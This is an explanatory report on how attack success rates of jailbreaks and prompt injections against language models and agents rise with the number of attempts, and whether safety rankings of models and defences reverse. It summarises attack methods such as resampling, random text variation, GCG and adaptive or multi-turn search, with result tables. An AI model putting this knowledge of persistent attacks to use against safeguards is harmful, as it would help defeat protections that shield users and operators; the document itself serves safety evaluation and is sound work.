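# How safety rankings of AI models change with the number of attack attempts

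## What is being ranked when models are ranked by attack success?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing email. The training works most of the time, but a user who rewords the request, disguises it or asks again sometimes gets an answer the model first refused to give. Such a success is called a jailbreak, and deliberately searching for jailbreaks to test a model is called red teaming.

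The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets through. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found ASR in 66 of them. A model with a lower ASR ranks as safer, but the rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. One model may have a lower ASR than another after one attempt but a higher ASR after a thousand, so their ranking can depend on how many attempts the tester allows.

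### From request to verdict

A measurement begins with a test set of requests, each describing one harmful task. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 of them, and AdvBench, another common set, has 520. The attacker turns a request into a prompt, which may be the bare request or something far more elaborate. The model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a list of refusal phrases, in which case any response containing none of the phrases counts as a success. One attempt is one pass through these steps, from prompt to verdict.

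*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading, because the rate is normally the share of the attacker's goals, or requests, that succeed, rather than the share of attacks. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and 20 of these 1,000 attempts succeed, each on a different request. The ASR is 20% (20 of 100 requests), not 2% (20 of 1,000 attempts).

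### One attempt and many

ASR@1 is the expected share of requests on which a single attempt succeeds. For years this was almost all anyone measured. Mazeika and colleagues, following earlier work, used greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same response. This method takes little compute and is reproducible, but it means that repeating a prompt can't change whether the attack succeeds.

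Deployed chatbots, by contrast, usually draw each token at random from the probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same prompt can therefore fail on one attempt and work on the next. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts on each request. Research practice has changed only in part. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues still describe greedy decoding as the dominant setup and ask researchers to clearly separate attacks that get one trial from attacks that get many.

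ASR@N is the measure for many trials: the expected share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. N is the attempt budget. If each attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the probability that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the attacker has about a 60% chance of getting through at least once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to show that the increase from 1% to 60% comes only from the extra attempts, with no improvement in the model or the attack.

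The 60% applies to a single request. For a test set, ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all requests, each with its own p. If the average p is 1%, ASR@N reaches 60% after 90 attempts only if every request has a p of 1%. It is lower if some requests are easier than others. A model's budget curve plots ASR@N against N, and it can level off but never fall. A reversal occurs when the model with the lower ASR@N at one value of N has the higher ASR@N at a larger value.

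"ASR at k" has more than one definition, so readers should check which one a paper uses. The usage in this report counts a request if at least one of k attempts succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the instability of jailbreaks, counts a request only if all k attempts succeed, so its curves fall as k grows and measure how reliable an attack is. For a request with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts give 99.9% under the "at least one" rule and 0.1% under the "all" rule.

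### Four ways of trying again

"More attempts" covers at least four different activities, and ASR@N fits some of them much better than others.

The simplest way to make repeated attempts is resampling, which means sending the identical prompt again and relying on the model's randomness to vary the response. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one response per request, their language-model judge counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted successes on half the requests, and an informal check by hand gave 42%. Because the prompt and the settings fix p, the formula above applies directly.

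An attacker can also vary the prompt each time. Hughes and colleagues made random surface changes to the text of 159 HarmBench requests, drawing a new variation for every attempt. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt with the unaltered prompt succeeded on 0.6% of the requests, while 100 variations succeeded on 41% and 10,000 on 78%. On the three models for which they give figures, the success rate after 500 varied attempts was 3.5 to 22 times the rate after resampling the same prompt 500 times. ASR@N also applies here, provided the attacker draws the variations independently; p is then the average chance of success over all variations.

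The two can be combined, and then a single N no longer suffices. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, writes ASR@(N, M) for N variations with M responses to each:

ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of 1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N,

where p is now the chance for one particular variation of one request. With M = 1 this is ordinary ASR@N. The split matters because all M responses to one variation share the luck of that variation. Imagine a request for which half of the variations never work and the other half work 2% of the time. A hundred variations with one response each succeed with probability 63%. One variation with a hundred responses succeeds with probability 43%, though the attacker has sent just as many prompts.

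In adaptive search, the attacker, often itself a language model, reads each failed response and writes a better prompt, while the target model sees none of this history. One such attack in the comparison reported in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) may query the target up to five times. One can still plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within N queries, but one cannot treat the queries as interchangeable draws with a common success probability p, because each new prompt depends on the earlier failures. Biroli's model therefore excludes iterative attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that their 60% figure may not apply to adaptive attacks.

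For some attacks, the number of attempts leaves out nearly all the computation involved. A widely used attack called GCG adjusts the prompt by computation on the model's internals. According to Beyer and colleagues, its default settings use 256,000 forward passes through the model, followed by one response for the judge. This counts as one attempt, though the computation per attempt is a separate problem from the number of attempts.

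Turns in a multi-turn attack are not separate attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines each response as depending on the whole history of prompts and responses, and the early turns may be harmless in themselves, serving only to prepare for later ones. The cleaner convention is to count the whole conversation as one attempt, as *Not All Turns Matter* does when it reports ASR@1 for conversations of up to five turns. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two figures that are easy to confuse. ASR@10 allows ten separate attempts, each of which may be a whole conversation, while ASR≤10@1 allows one conversation and counts the request as a success if any of the first ten turns succeeds. *MT-JailBench* sets separate limits for turns, retries, interactions with the target and sampled strategies.

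ASR@N and its formula describe independent attempts, which can be resampled prompts, independently varied prompts, or entirely new conversations. For an adaptive search, ASR@N only records what happened in that search.

### Reading the curve off recorded attempts

Nobody needs to run a separate experiment for every N. Suppose a tester makes n attempts on a request and c of them succeed. What would an attacker with a smaller budget N have achieved? Pick N of the n recorded attempts at random. There are C(n, N) ways to do this, where C(n, N) is the number of ways of choosing N items out of n, and C(n − c, N) of them contain nothing but failures. The estimate for the request is therefore

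1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

and the average of this over all requests estimates ASR@N.

If a request has one success in ten attempts and the budget is five, C(9, 5) = 126 and C(10, 5) = 252, so the estimated ASR@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 50%. This is because the one success is as likely to be among the five attempts drawn as among the five left out. If two more requests have zero and five successes in ten attempts, their estimates are 0% and 99.6%. The estimated ASR@5 for the three requests together is then 49.9%, while their ASR@1 is 20%.

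The formula comes from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to estimate how often at least one of k programs written by a model passes its tests, based on 200 programs per task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of repeated sampling, applied the same estimator to jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues estimate much the same quantity by simulation, drawing from recorded attempts without replacement and repeating the draw 100 times.

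The estimator above is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. A simpler method is to substitute the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, in the example. Chen and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average.

The formula has conditions. The tester must fix n beforehand and continue after the first success, since stopping there would distort c/n. N cannot exceed n. A request with no successes contributes zero at every budget the data cover, whether its true p is zero or one in a million. Each response must also come from a separate attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which every stored response was genuine but all of them replicated one attempt. The formula gave an exact answer about the stored responses, but that answer had no bearing on what an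 attacker could do with N tries.

### What has to stay the same

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model, the attack, the judge, the requests and the number of attempts, N. To compare models alone, a tester has to change the model and keep the other four fixed.

The attack is perhaps the easiest of the three to underrate. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests against the model Vicuna-7B and on 50% against Qwen3-8B. A persuasion attack succeeded on 100% against Vicuna and 36% against Qwen3. Each attack used the same procedure on both models, with the same judge and the same 50 requests. Which model is safer? By the fictional attack Vicuna, by the persuasion attack Qwen3. (The authors do not claim statistical significance for such differences, and averaged over all eight attacks Vicuna was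 the most vulnerable of their three models whichever judge they used.)

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges score the same responses. Under OpenAI's moderation classifier, the attack success rate was 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. Under the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, though this second gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The judges disagree partly because they make errors and partly because they define harm differently.

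Chouldechova and colleagues examined one published set of supposedly harmful prompts and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten prompts in its political activities category, they judged only one to be a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test. A model that answers the other nine gets a higher attack success rate, even though it has arguably done little wrong.

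"This model" also needs to be defined, because the same weights can run under different settings. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B and got an ASR of 77% with the recommended chat format, but 47% without the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 sampling settings on two Llama 2 models. ASR@1 stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature. Most of these settings would therefore have looked equally safe in a test of single attempts.

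*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that organisations use different threat models (assumptions about what the attacker can do), attempt budgets and judges. These differences make it hard to compare scores for models from different sources.

### Models that change places and attacks that change places

Much of the published evidence for reversals compares attacks rather than models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on one model, GPT-4.1-mini. An attack from a specially trained prompt generator did better with one attempt, but simple random variation of the text had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The result helps a red-teamer choose an attack, but a buyer can't tell from it whether GPT-4.1-mini is safer than another model at either number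 of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a reversal between attacks. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack succeeded 64% of the time and the fictional-scenario attack 32%, but after a change of protocol the rates were 16% and 66%. The new protocol changed the structure of the search as well as the number of attempts, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the number of attempts alone. They report no reversal in the overall order of the models in their data. Zhang and colleagues ranked attacks rather than models, and that ranking changed substantially when they gave five multi-turn attacks equal budgets and a common judge.

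Some published attack success rates can't be meaningfully compared because the attacks had different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published result in which one method beat GCG by 89% to 31% on Llama 2 13B. The winning method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG was scored on a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

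Showing that two models trade places in a safety ranking requires testing both at two or more values of N, with the same attack, judge and requests. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. It compares the usual single greedy response with many sampled responses in attacks on four open models, and reports that the models' safety ranking can differ between the two.

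## In which experiments has the order of models changed?

The clearest reversal comes from Beyer and colleagues, who attacked four small open models with the first 100 requests in HarmBench. Google's Gemma 3 1B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had only their developers' ordinary safety training. The other two had extra defences. A version of Llama 3 8B had circuit breakers, a kind of training that steers the model's internal processing towards nonsense when it starts on harmful content. A "deeply aligned" version of Llama 2 7B had been trained to return to refusing even after it had begun to comply.

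The researchers constructed each attack's prompts in the usual way, then sampled many responses to those prompts at temperature 0.7. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates harm from 0 to 1, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

### Gemma and Llama under eight attacks

The reversal appears with GCG, the attack that adjusts a prompt by computation on the model's internals. Gemma looks much safer than Llama 3.1 when a tester samples one response per request, but somewhat less safe when the tester samples 50. Standard GCG tries to make the model open its response with an affirmative phrase. After 250 steps, the ASR with one response per request was 20% for Gemma and 37% for Llama 3.1. With 50 responses, it was 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama 3.1.

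Beyer and colleagues also ran GCG for only five steps, and with a different objective, which makes the first token of the response as unpredictable as possible. This objective is meant to produce varied responses, some of which may be harmful, instead of one particular opening. The order of the two models stays the same in these three other configurations. The researchers also tried four other attacks, and the table gives all eight results.

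| Attack | Gemma 3 1B, ASR@1 → ASR@50 | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1 → ASR@50 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, standard objective, 250 steps | 20% → 87% | 37% → 79% | reverses |
| GCG, standard objective, 5 steps | 11% → 44% | 22% → 46% | holds |
| GCG, unpredictable first token, 250 steps | 6% → 79% | 29% → 84% | holds |
| GCG, unpredictable first token, 5 steps | 11% → 56% | 23% → 64% | holds |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% → 84% | 37% → 68% | tied at 1 |
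| AutoDAN | 61% → 96% | 71% → 96% | tied at 50 |
| BEAST | 9% → 27% | 21% → 52% | holds |
| PAIR | 18% → 44% | 12% → 36% | holds |

In a separate comparison of all five attack methods, the order reversed again under the standard GCG attack, with Gemma rising from 25% to 73% and Llama 3.1 from 32% to 65%. These figures may differ from the earlier ones because the researchers match computation per model parameter when they compare models directly.

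Beyer and colleagues say Gemma overtakes Llama 3.1 because it tends to produce rare but severe responses, which a single attempt will usually miss. The GCG results fit this explanation. Gemma gains on Llama 3.1 between one attempt and 50 in all four configurations. In the three where it stays behind, the gap shrinks from 11 points to 2, from 23 to 5 and from 12 to 8.

But this can't be a fixed trait of Gemma, because other attacks widen the gap between the two models. Under BEAST, Llama 3.1's ASR goes from 12 points above Gemma's to 25 points above. The gap also grows when the attacker just repeats the bare request. At temperature 0.7, Gemma's ASR rose from 7% with one attempt to 19% with ten, 32% with 100 and 45% with 1,000, while Llama 3.1's rose from 12% to 31%, 44% and 61%. Whether two models change places therefore depends on the attack as well as the models. This pair does so within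 50 attempts under GCG, but keeps its order through 1,000 repeated requests.

The reversal could have come from a change in the type of response as well as the number, because the single response was greedy while the 50 were random samples. With bare requests, Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 16% with one greedy response and 12% with one sampled response, while Gemma had 8% and 7%. Across all their experiments, however, Beyer and colleagues found no significant difference between single greedy and single sampled responses (16.4% against 14.1%, p = 0.063). A difference of a few points is also too small to explain Gemma's 17-point advantage at one attempt.

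The accuracy of the judge, StrongREJECT, is the more serious worry. Two people checked 400 responses that it had marked as harmful. They agreed with it on only 59% of the greedy responses, and on 54% of the cases where it had flagged a single response out of many. The researchers then lowered the ASRs to allow for these errors. Under GCG, the models still change order with more attempts, as Gemma's corrected ASR rises from 20% to 70% and Llama 3.1's from 25% to 62%.

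### Four defended pairs that hold and one that wobbles

The order is steadier within the other pairs of models in the same experiments. In every configuration, both defended models have a lower ASR than both undefended ones, with one attempt and with 50. Under 250 steps of standard GCG, the deeply aligned Llama 2's ASR rises from 4% with one attempt to 52% with 50, but stays well below those of Gemma and Llama 3.1.

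The two defended models are harder to rank against each other. In that same configuration, the circuit-breaker model goes from 2% at one attempt to 11% at 50, while the gap between it and the deep-alignment model grows from 2 points to 41. With the unpredictable-first-token objective, both models are at 1% after one attempt, but after 50 the circuit-breaker model is at 7% and the deep-alignment model is at 55%. The order doesn't reverse in either case, but a tester with one attempt per request would have learned almost nothing about which defence is stronger.

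When both defences hold up, their order changes by small margins. Under BEAST, the circuit-breaker model has the higher ASR at one attempt (1% against 0%) and the lower ASR at 50 (3% against 4%). Each gap is a single request out of 100, and the two models tie at 50 attempts after correction for judge errors. The order also changes with bare requests at temperature 1.0, where the circuit-breaker model's ASR is one point higher than the other model's after ten attempts, two points lower after 100 and four points higher after 1,000. These changes meet the definition of a swap, but they are too small to be a reason for choosing one defence over the other.

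### Six commercial models from 50 to 10,000 attempts

Hughes and colleagues cover a much wider range of attempt budgets. They published the ASRs of six commercial models at seven budgets for their random text variations. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the figures are useful here for the shape of the curves, not for choosing a product.

| Model | N = 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 10,000 |
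|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.9% | 65.8% | 75.2% | 80.1% | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 64.1% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 49.4% | 58.8% | 66.0% | 74.4% | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 56.6% | 62.7% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.4% | 18.4% | 28.9% | 35.2% | 41.6% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
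| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 11.1% | 17.9% | 23.5% | 29.6% | 47.7% | 49.7% |

Of the 15 pairs among the six models, 14 keep the same order at all seven budgets, from N = 50 to N = 10,000 attempts. Most of these pairs are never close; for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about 21 points above Gemini 1.5 Flash at N = 50 and still 14 points above it at N = 10,000.

The exception is Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini. Opus has the higher ASR up to N = 250, by 3.4 points at N = 50 and 0.6 points at N = 250. GPT-4o-mini has the higher ASR from N = 500 onwards, by 0.5 points at N = 500 and 2.5 points at N = 10,000. Each of the 159 requests is worth 0.63 points, so the gap is less than one request at N = 500 and four requests at N = 10,000. Corrections by human graders may have created part of the gap at N = 10,000, and the swap disappears if one compares the models at equal dollar cost instead of equal numbers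 of attempts.

The published figures start at N = 50, so they can't rule out swaps at smaller budgets. This matters because every swap Beyer and colleagues found between Gemma and Llama 3.1 occurred at a budget between 1 and 50.

The type of input mattered more in this study than the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues also gave the same six models the requests as images of text, with up to 7,200 variations. With images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 33% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 46%, whereas with text and the same number of attempts, Sonnet's ASR was 16 points higher than Flash's. The order of Opus and GPT-4o-mini at N = 7,200 also reversed between text and images, with image ASRs of 88% for Opus and 67% for GPT-4o-mini.

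### Why similar slopes keep the order stable

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula describes most of their budget curves well:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b).

The left-hand side is large when the ASR is small and zero when the ASR is 100%. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula gives a straight falling line, and a higher line means a safer model. The number a sets the line's height (its intercept), and b sets how steeply it falls (its slope).

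The researchers report that the slope is similar for many models while the intercept differs a great deal. If every model had exactly the same slope, the lines would be parallel, and extra attempts would raise every model's ASR without changing their order.

Real slopes are never exactly equal, so the question is how unequal they have to be. Suppose that the safer model has the higher line (a₁ > a₂) but also the steeper one (b₁ > b₂). Setting the two formulas equal shows that the lines meet at

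N = (a₁ / a₂)^(1 / (b₁ − b₂)).

When a₁ is twice a₂, the models change places at N = 2⁵ (32 attempts) if their slopes differ by 0.2, and at N = 2²⁰ (about a million) if their slopes differ by 0.05. A small difference in slope therefore puts the reversal beyond the number of attempts any tester would try, unless the two models start very close together.

Hughes and colleagues describe the slopes as similar, while Feng and colleagues write that the fitted slope varies substantially. They differ partly because Feng and colleagues consider changes of attack, model and judge together, while Hughes and colleagues compare models under one attack and one judge. Still, "similar" somewhat overstates how close the slopes are. A straight line through the first and last figures in the table above has a slope of 0.24 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 0.37 for both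 Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini.

These differences are big enough to cause reversals, but mostly they don't, because the models with the higher ASR at N = 50 also tend to have the steeper lines, so the lines spread apart. Flash has a slightly steeper line than Sonnet, but the difference is under 0.01, and on that trend the two would meet only after more attempts than anyone could ever send. Only GPT-4o-mini starts with an ASR just below a rival's and has a clearly steeper line, and it does overtake that rival. The order of 14 of the 15 pairs is therefore stable partly because of which six models were tested, and the formula doesn't guarantee the same for another set.

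### Defended versions of the same model

Coalson and Hong (2026) used the same attack to compare defences in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They tested two open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, in six versions each: the original and five with different protective training. Each kind of training changes the model's weights, so the versions are in effect different models, and the comparison is a fair test of whether their order changes with N.

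RT trains the model on examples in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal. CAT trains it against disturbances to the numerical representation of the input, and LAT against disturbances to the model's internal activity. DeepRefusal removes an internal signal associated with refusing at random points in the network and trains the model to refuse anyway. Coalson and Hong's own method works in several rounds, each of which finds a signal that produces refusals, blocks it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to build another.

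| Version | Llama 2 7B: N = 1,200 | 2,400 | 7,200 | Gemma 2 2B: N = 1,200 | 2,400 | 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 73.9% | 79.1% | 82.0% |
| RT | 40.7% | 53.3% | 58.0% | 7.8% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| CAT | 17.3% | 19.2% | 22.0% | 32.9% | 40.6% | 48.0% |
| LAT | 9.6% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 19.6% | 24.0% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
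| Coalson and Hong's method | 8.4% | 10.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 12.0% |

On Llama 2, CAT and DeepRefusal switch order. DeepRefusal's ASR is 5.6 points lower than CAT's at N = 1,200, but 0.4 points higher at N = 2,400 and 2 points higher at N = 7,200. The other 14 pairs keep the same order, although the gap between LAT and CAT shrinks from 7.7 points to 2.

On Gemma 2, only RT and Coalson and Hong's new method change order, and the two are practically tied throughout. The new method is 0.3 points better at N = 1,200, level at 2,400, 0.4 points worse at 3,600, 0.2 points better at 4,800 and level again after that.

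All twelve ASRs at N = 7,200 are multiples of 2%, as they would be if the test set had 50 requests. In that case, the final gap between CAT and DeepRefusal is one request.

In their main experiment, Coalson and Hong sent 200 harmful prompts without any attack to each of the five defended versions of Llama 2, and all five had an ASR of 0.0%. After 7,200 variations per request, their ASRs ranged from 14% to 58%. A tester who sent each unmodified request once would have ranked the five versions equally, although their ASRs differ by up to about a factor of four under sustained attack.

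The averages over the six attacks in that main experiment also give a different order. On Llama 2, RT does better than CAT on the six-attack average (2.2% against 8.8%) but far worse under thousands of random variations (58% against 22%). On Gemma 2, Coalson and Hong's method comes first on the six-attack average, but at N = 7,200 it ties with RT for third place, behind DeepRefusal and LAT. These changes can't be attributed to the number of attempts, because the attacks also differ.

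### A reversal between attacks, and what the same data say about models

Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that the order of the attacks reversed at N = 15. By N = 1,000, random text variation led the trained prompt generator, ADV-LLM, by 92.6% to 75.2%. Because the experiment involved only one model, it doesn't count as another case of models changing order.

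Feng and colleagues also ran their attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, which allows some comparison between models. With random text variation and HarmBench's classifier as the judge, Llama 3.1 reached an ASR of 95% at N = 484 and 97.6% at N = 1,000. GPT-4.1-mini reached 92.6% at N = 1,000, and its ASR can't have been higher at N = 484 because ASR never falls as N increases. So GPT-4.1-mini had the lower ASR at both budgets.

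The same reasoning settles the order at two budgets for three more combinations of attack and judge. With ADV-LLM and a language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini has the lower ASR from N = 20 to N = 1,000. With Jailbreak-R1, an attack model trained to vary its strategies, Llama 3.1 has the lower ASR at N = 200 and N = 1,000 under either judge. In all four cases, the order stays the same as N grows, but it changes with the attack. At N = 1,000 with the language-model judge, ADV-LLM has an ASR of 72% on GPT-4.1-mini and 99% on Llama 3.1, while Jailbreak-R1 has an ASR of 98% on GPT-4.1-mini and 93% on Llama 3.1. This may be partly because ADV-LLM's developers trained it on a close relative of Llama 3.1.

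### An adaptive search on four open models

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of attack. An attacking model writes a simulated conversation that ends in the harmful request, and sends it to the target as a single attempt. A judge scores the response from 0 to 5, and the attacking model uses the scores of earlier conversations to write better ones. It could make up to 100 attempts on each request, and the paper gives results after 10, 50 and 100.

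The researchers used 50 HarmBench requests and reported attack success rates (ASR) at two harm-score thresholds. ASR@4 requires a score of at least 4 (nearly complete harmful instructions), and ASR@5 requires a score of 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). The number in each label is the harm score, not the number of attempts.

At the stricter threshold, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B went from 28% after ten attempts to 46% after 50 and 72% after 100. Over the same numbers of attempts, Llama 3.1 70B went from 36% to 68% and 90%, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20B from 48% to 78% and 90%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 62% to 88% and 94%. No two models swapped places, though Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-20B were tied after 100 attempts.

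No pair swaps at the looser threshold either, but there the ranking dissolves. Qwen3-8B is at 100% after only ten attempts, Llama 3.1 70B gets there by 50 and gpt-oss-20B by 100. Only gpt-oss-120B, at 90%, can still be told apart from the rest. (It was also the main judge in these experiments, and so scored its own responses.)

One pair of models changes order between the two thresholds. After ten attempts, Llama 3.1 70B is more vulnerable than gpt-oss-20B if a score of 4 is enough to count as a success (96% against 76%), but less vulnerable if only a score of 5 counts (36% against 48%). The budget, the attack and the responses are the same in both cases.

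### How many pairs swap and how many hold

For a count across these five papers, a pair of models *holds* if the same model has the lower ASR at every budget compared, and *swaps* if each model has the lower ASR at some budget. The remaining pairs tie at one or more budgets and never swap. Each attack configuration and each threshold in the adaptive search counts separately, but the standard 250-step GCG attack, which Beyer and colleagues report twice, counts once.

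| Experiments | Comparisons | Hold | Swap | Level at some budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, eight attacks, N = 1 and 50 | 48 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Beyer and colleagues, bare requests at two temperatures, N = 1 to 1,000 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Hughes and colleagues, text, N = 50 to 10,000 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Coalson and Hong, two base models, N = 1,200 to 7,200 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Feng and colleagues, four combinations of attack and judge | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
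| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, two thresholds, N = 10 to 100 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 121 | 106 | 7 | 8 |

The 121 comparisons are far from independent, since 60 of them involve the same four models. Many also compare a defended model with an undefended one, where a swap was never likely. The 7 swaps therefore don't estimate how often two similar products would change places. The swaps also differ greatly in size. In three, all between the two defended models of Beyer and colleagues, the gaps never exceed four requests out of 100. In a fourth, between RT and Coalson and Hong's method, they stay below half a point. CAT and DeepRefusal end 2 points apart, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini end 2.5 points apart. Only Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, under the standard GCG attack, are more than five points apart both before and after they change places.

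## Does the order change among recent frontier models and agents?

Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B are small open models. Figures for current frontier models come mostly from tests of agents, which are models that use tools, edit files or operate a computer. The usual attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. These tests use scenarios instead of requests, where a scenario is one task with one harmful goal for the attacker.

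### Prompt injection at 1, 10, 15 and 100 attempts

The security firm Gray Swan runs several of the benchmarks on which Anthropic reports results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against one model, Opus 4.5, at three attack budgets: 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder than the average. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%.

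VentureBeat reported a similar increase for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, the attacker's success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. This increase and the previous one are large enough that the order of models could change with more attempts, but a curve for one model can't show whether it does.

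Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is the most detailed recent source for comparing models, though these two are one version behind the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card includes results from a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several AI developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan picked the attacks from public competitions because they worked against many models.

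| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

All three pairs keep their order, and the gaps widen. Opus 5's ASR is 0.2 points lower than Fable 5's after one attempt and 1.7 points lower after 15. Fable 5.1's figures come from only five successful attacks in 7,124 trials, so the exact shape of its curve is uncertain. Every model from another developer did worse after 15 attempts. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an ASR of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

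These numbers measure whole products more than individual models. For example, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a cybersecurity risk, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Older models answered in 23% of the Fable 5.1 trials and 60% of the Fable 5 trials.

Figures from different versions of the benchmark also cannot be combined into a single curve. On an earlier version, according to The Decoder, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts and Fable 5 had 2.8%. Both rates are more than twice as high on the newer version, which has more scenarios and attacks and includes the fallback to older models.

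### 200 attempts by a trained attacker

Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a far more persistent automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Shade had been trained on these same scenarios, which real attackers would rarely have. In a third test, testers took attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and tried them ten times in each of 110 browser environments.

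For every test, Anthropic reports two figures. The share of all attempts that succeeded estimates ASR@1, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded gives ASR@200 (or ASR@10 for the browser). The table shows both for the four models with extended thinking on. Probes are an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions, and auto mode adds a check on the agent's actions.

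| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% → 31/40 | 9.70% → 31/40 | 2.68% → 27/40 | 0.3% → 7/40 |
| Same, with probes | 2.05% → 18/40 | 2.42% → 20/40 | 0.39% → 11/40 | 0.09% → 5/40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 38/40 | 86.87% → 40/40 | 90.93% → 40/40 | 19.47% → 36/40 |
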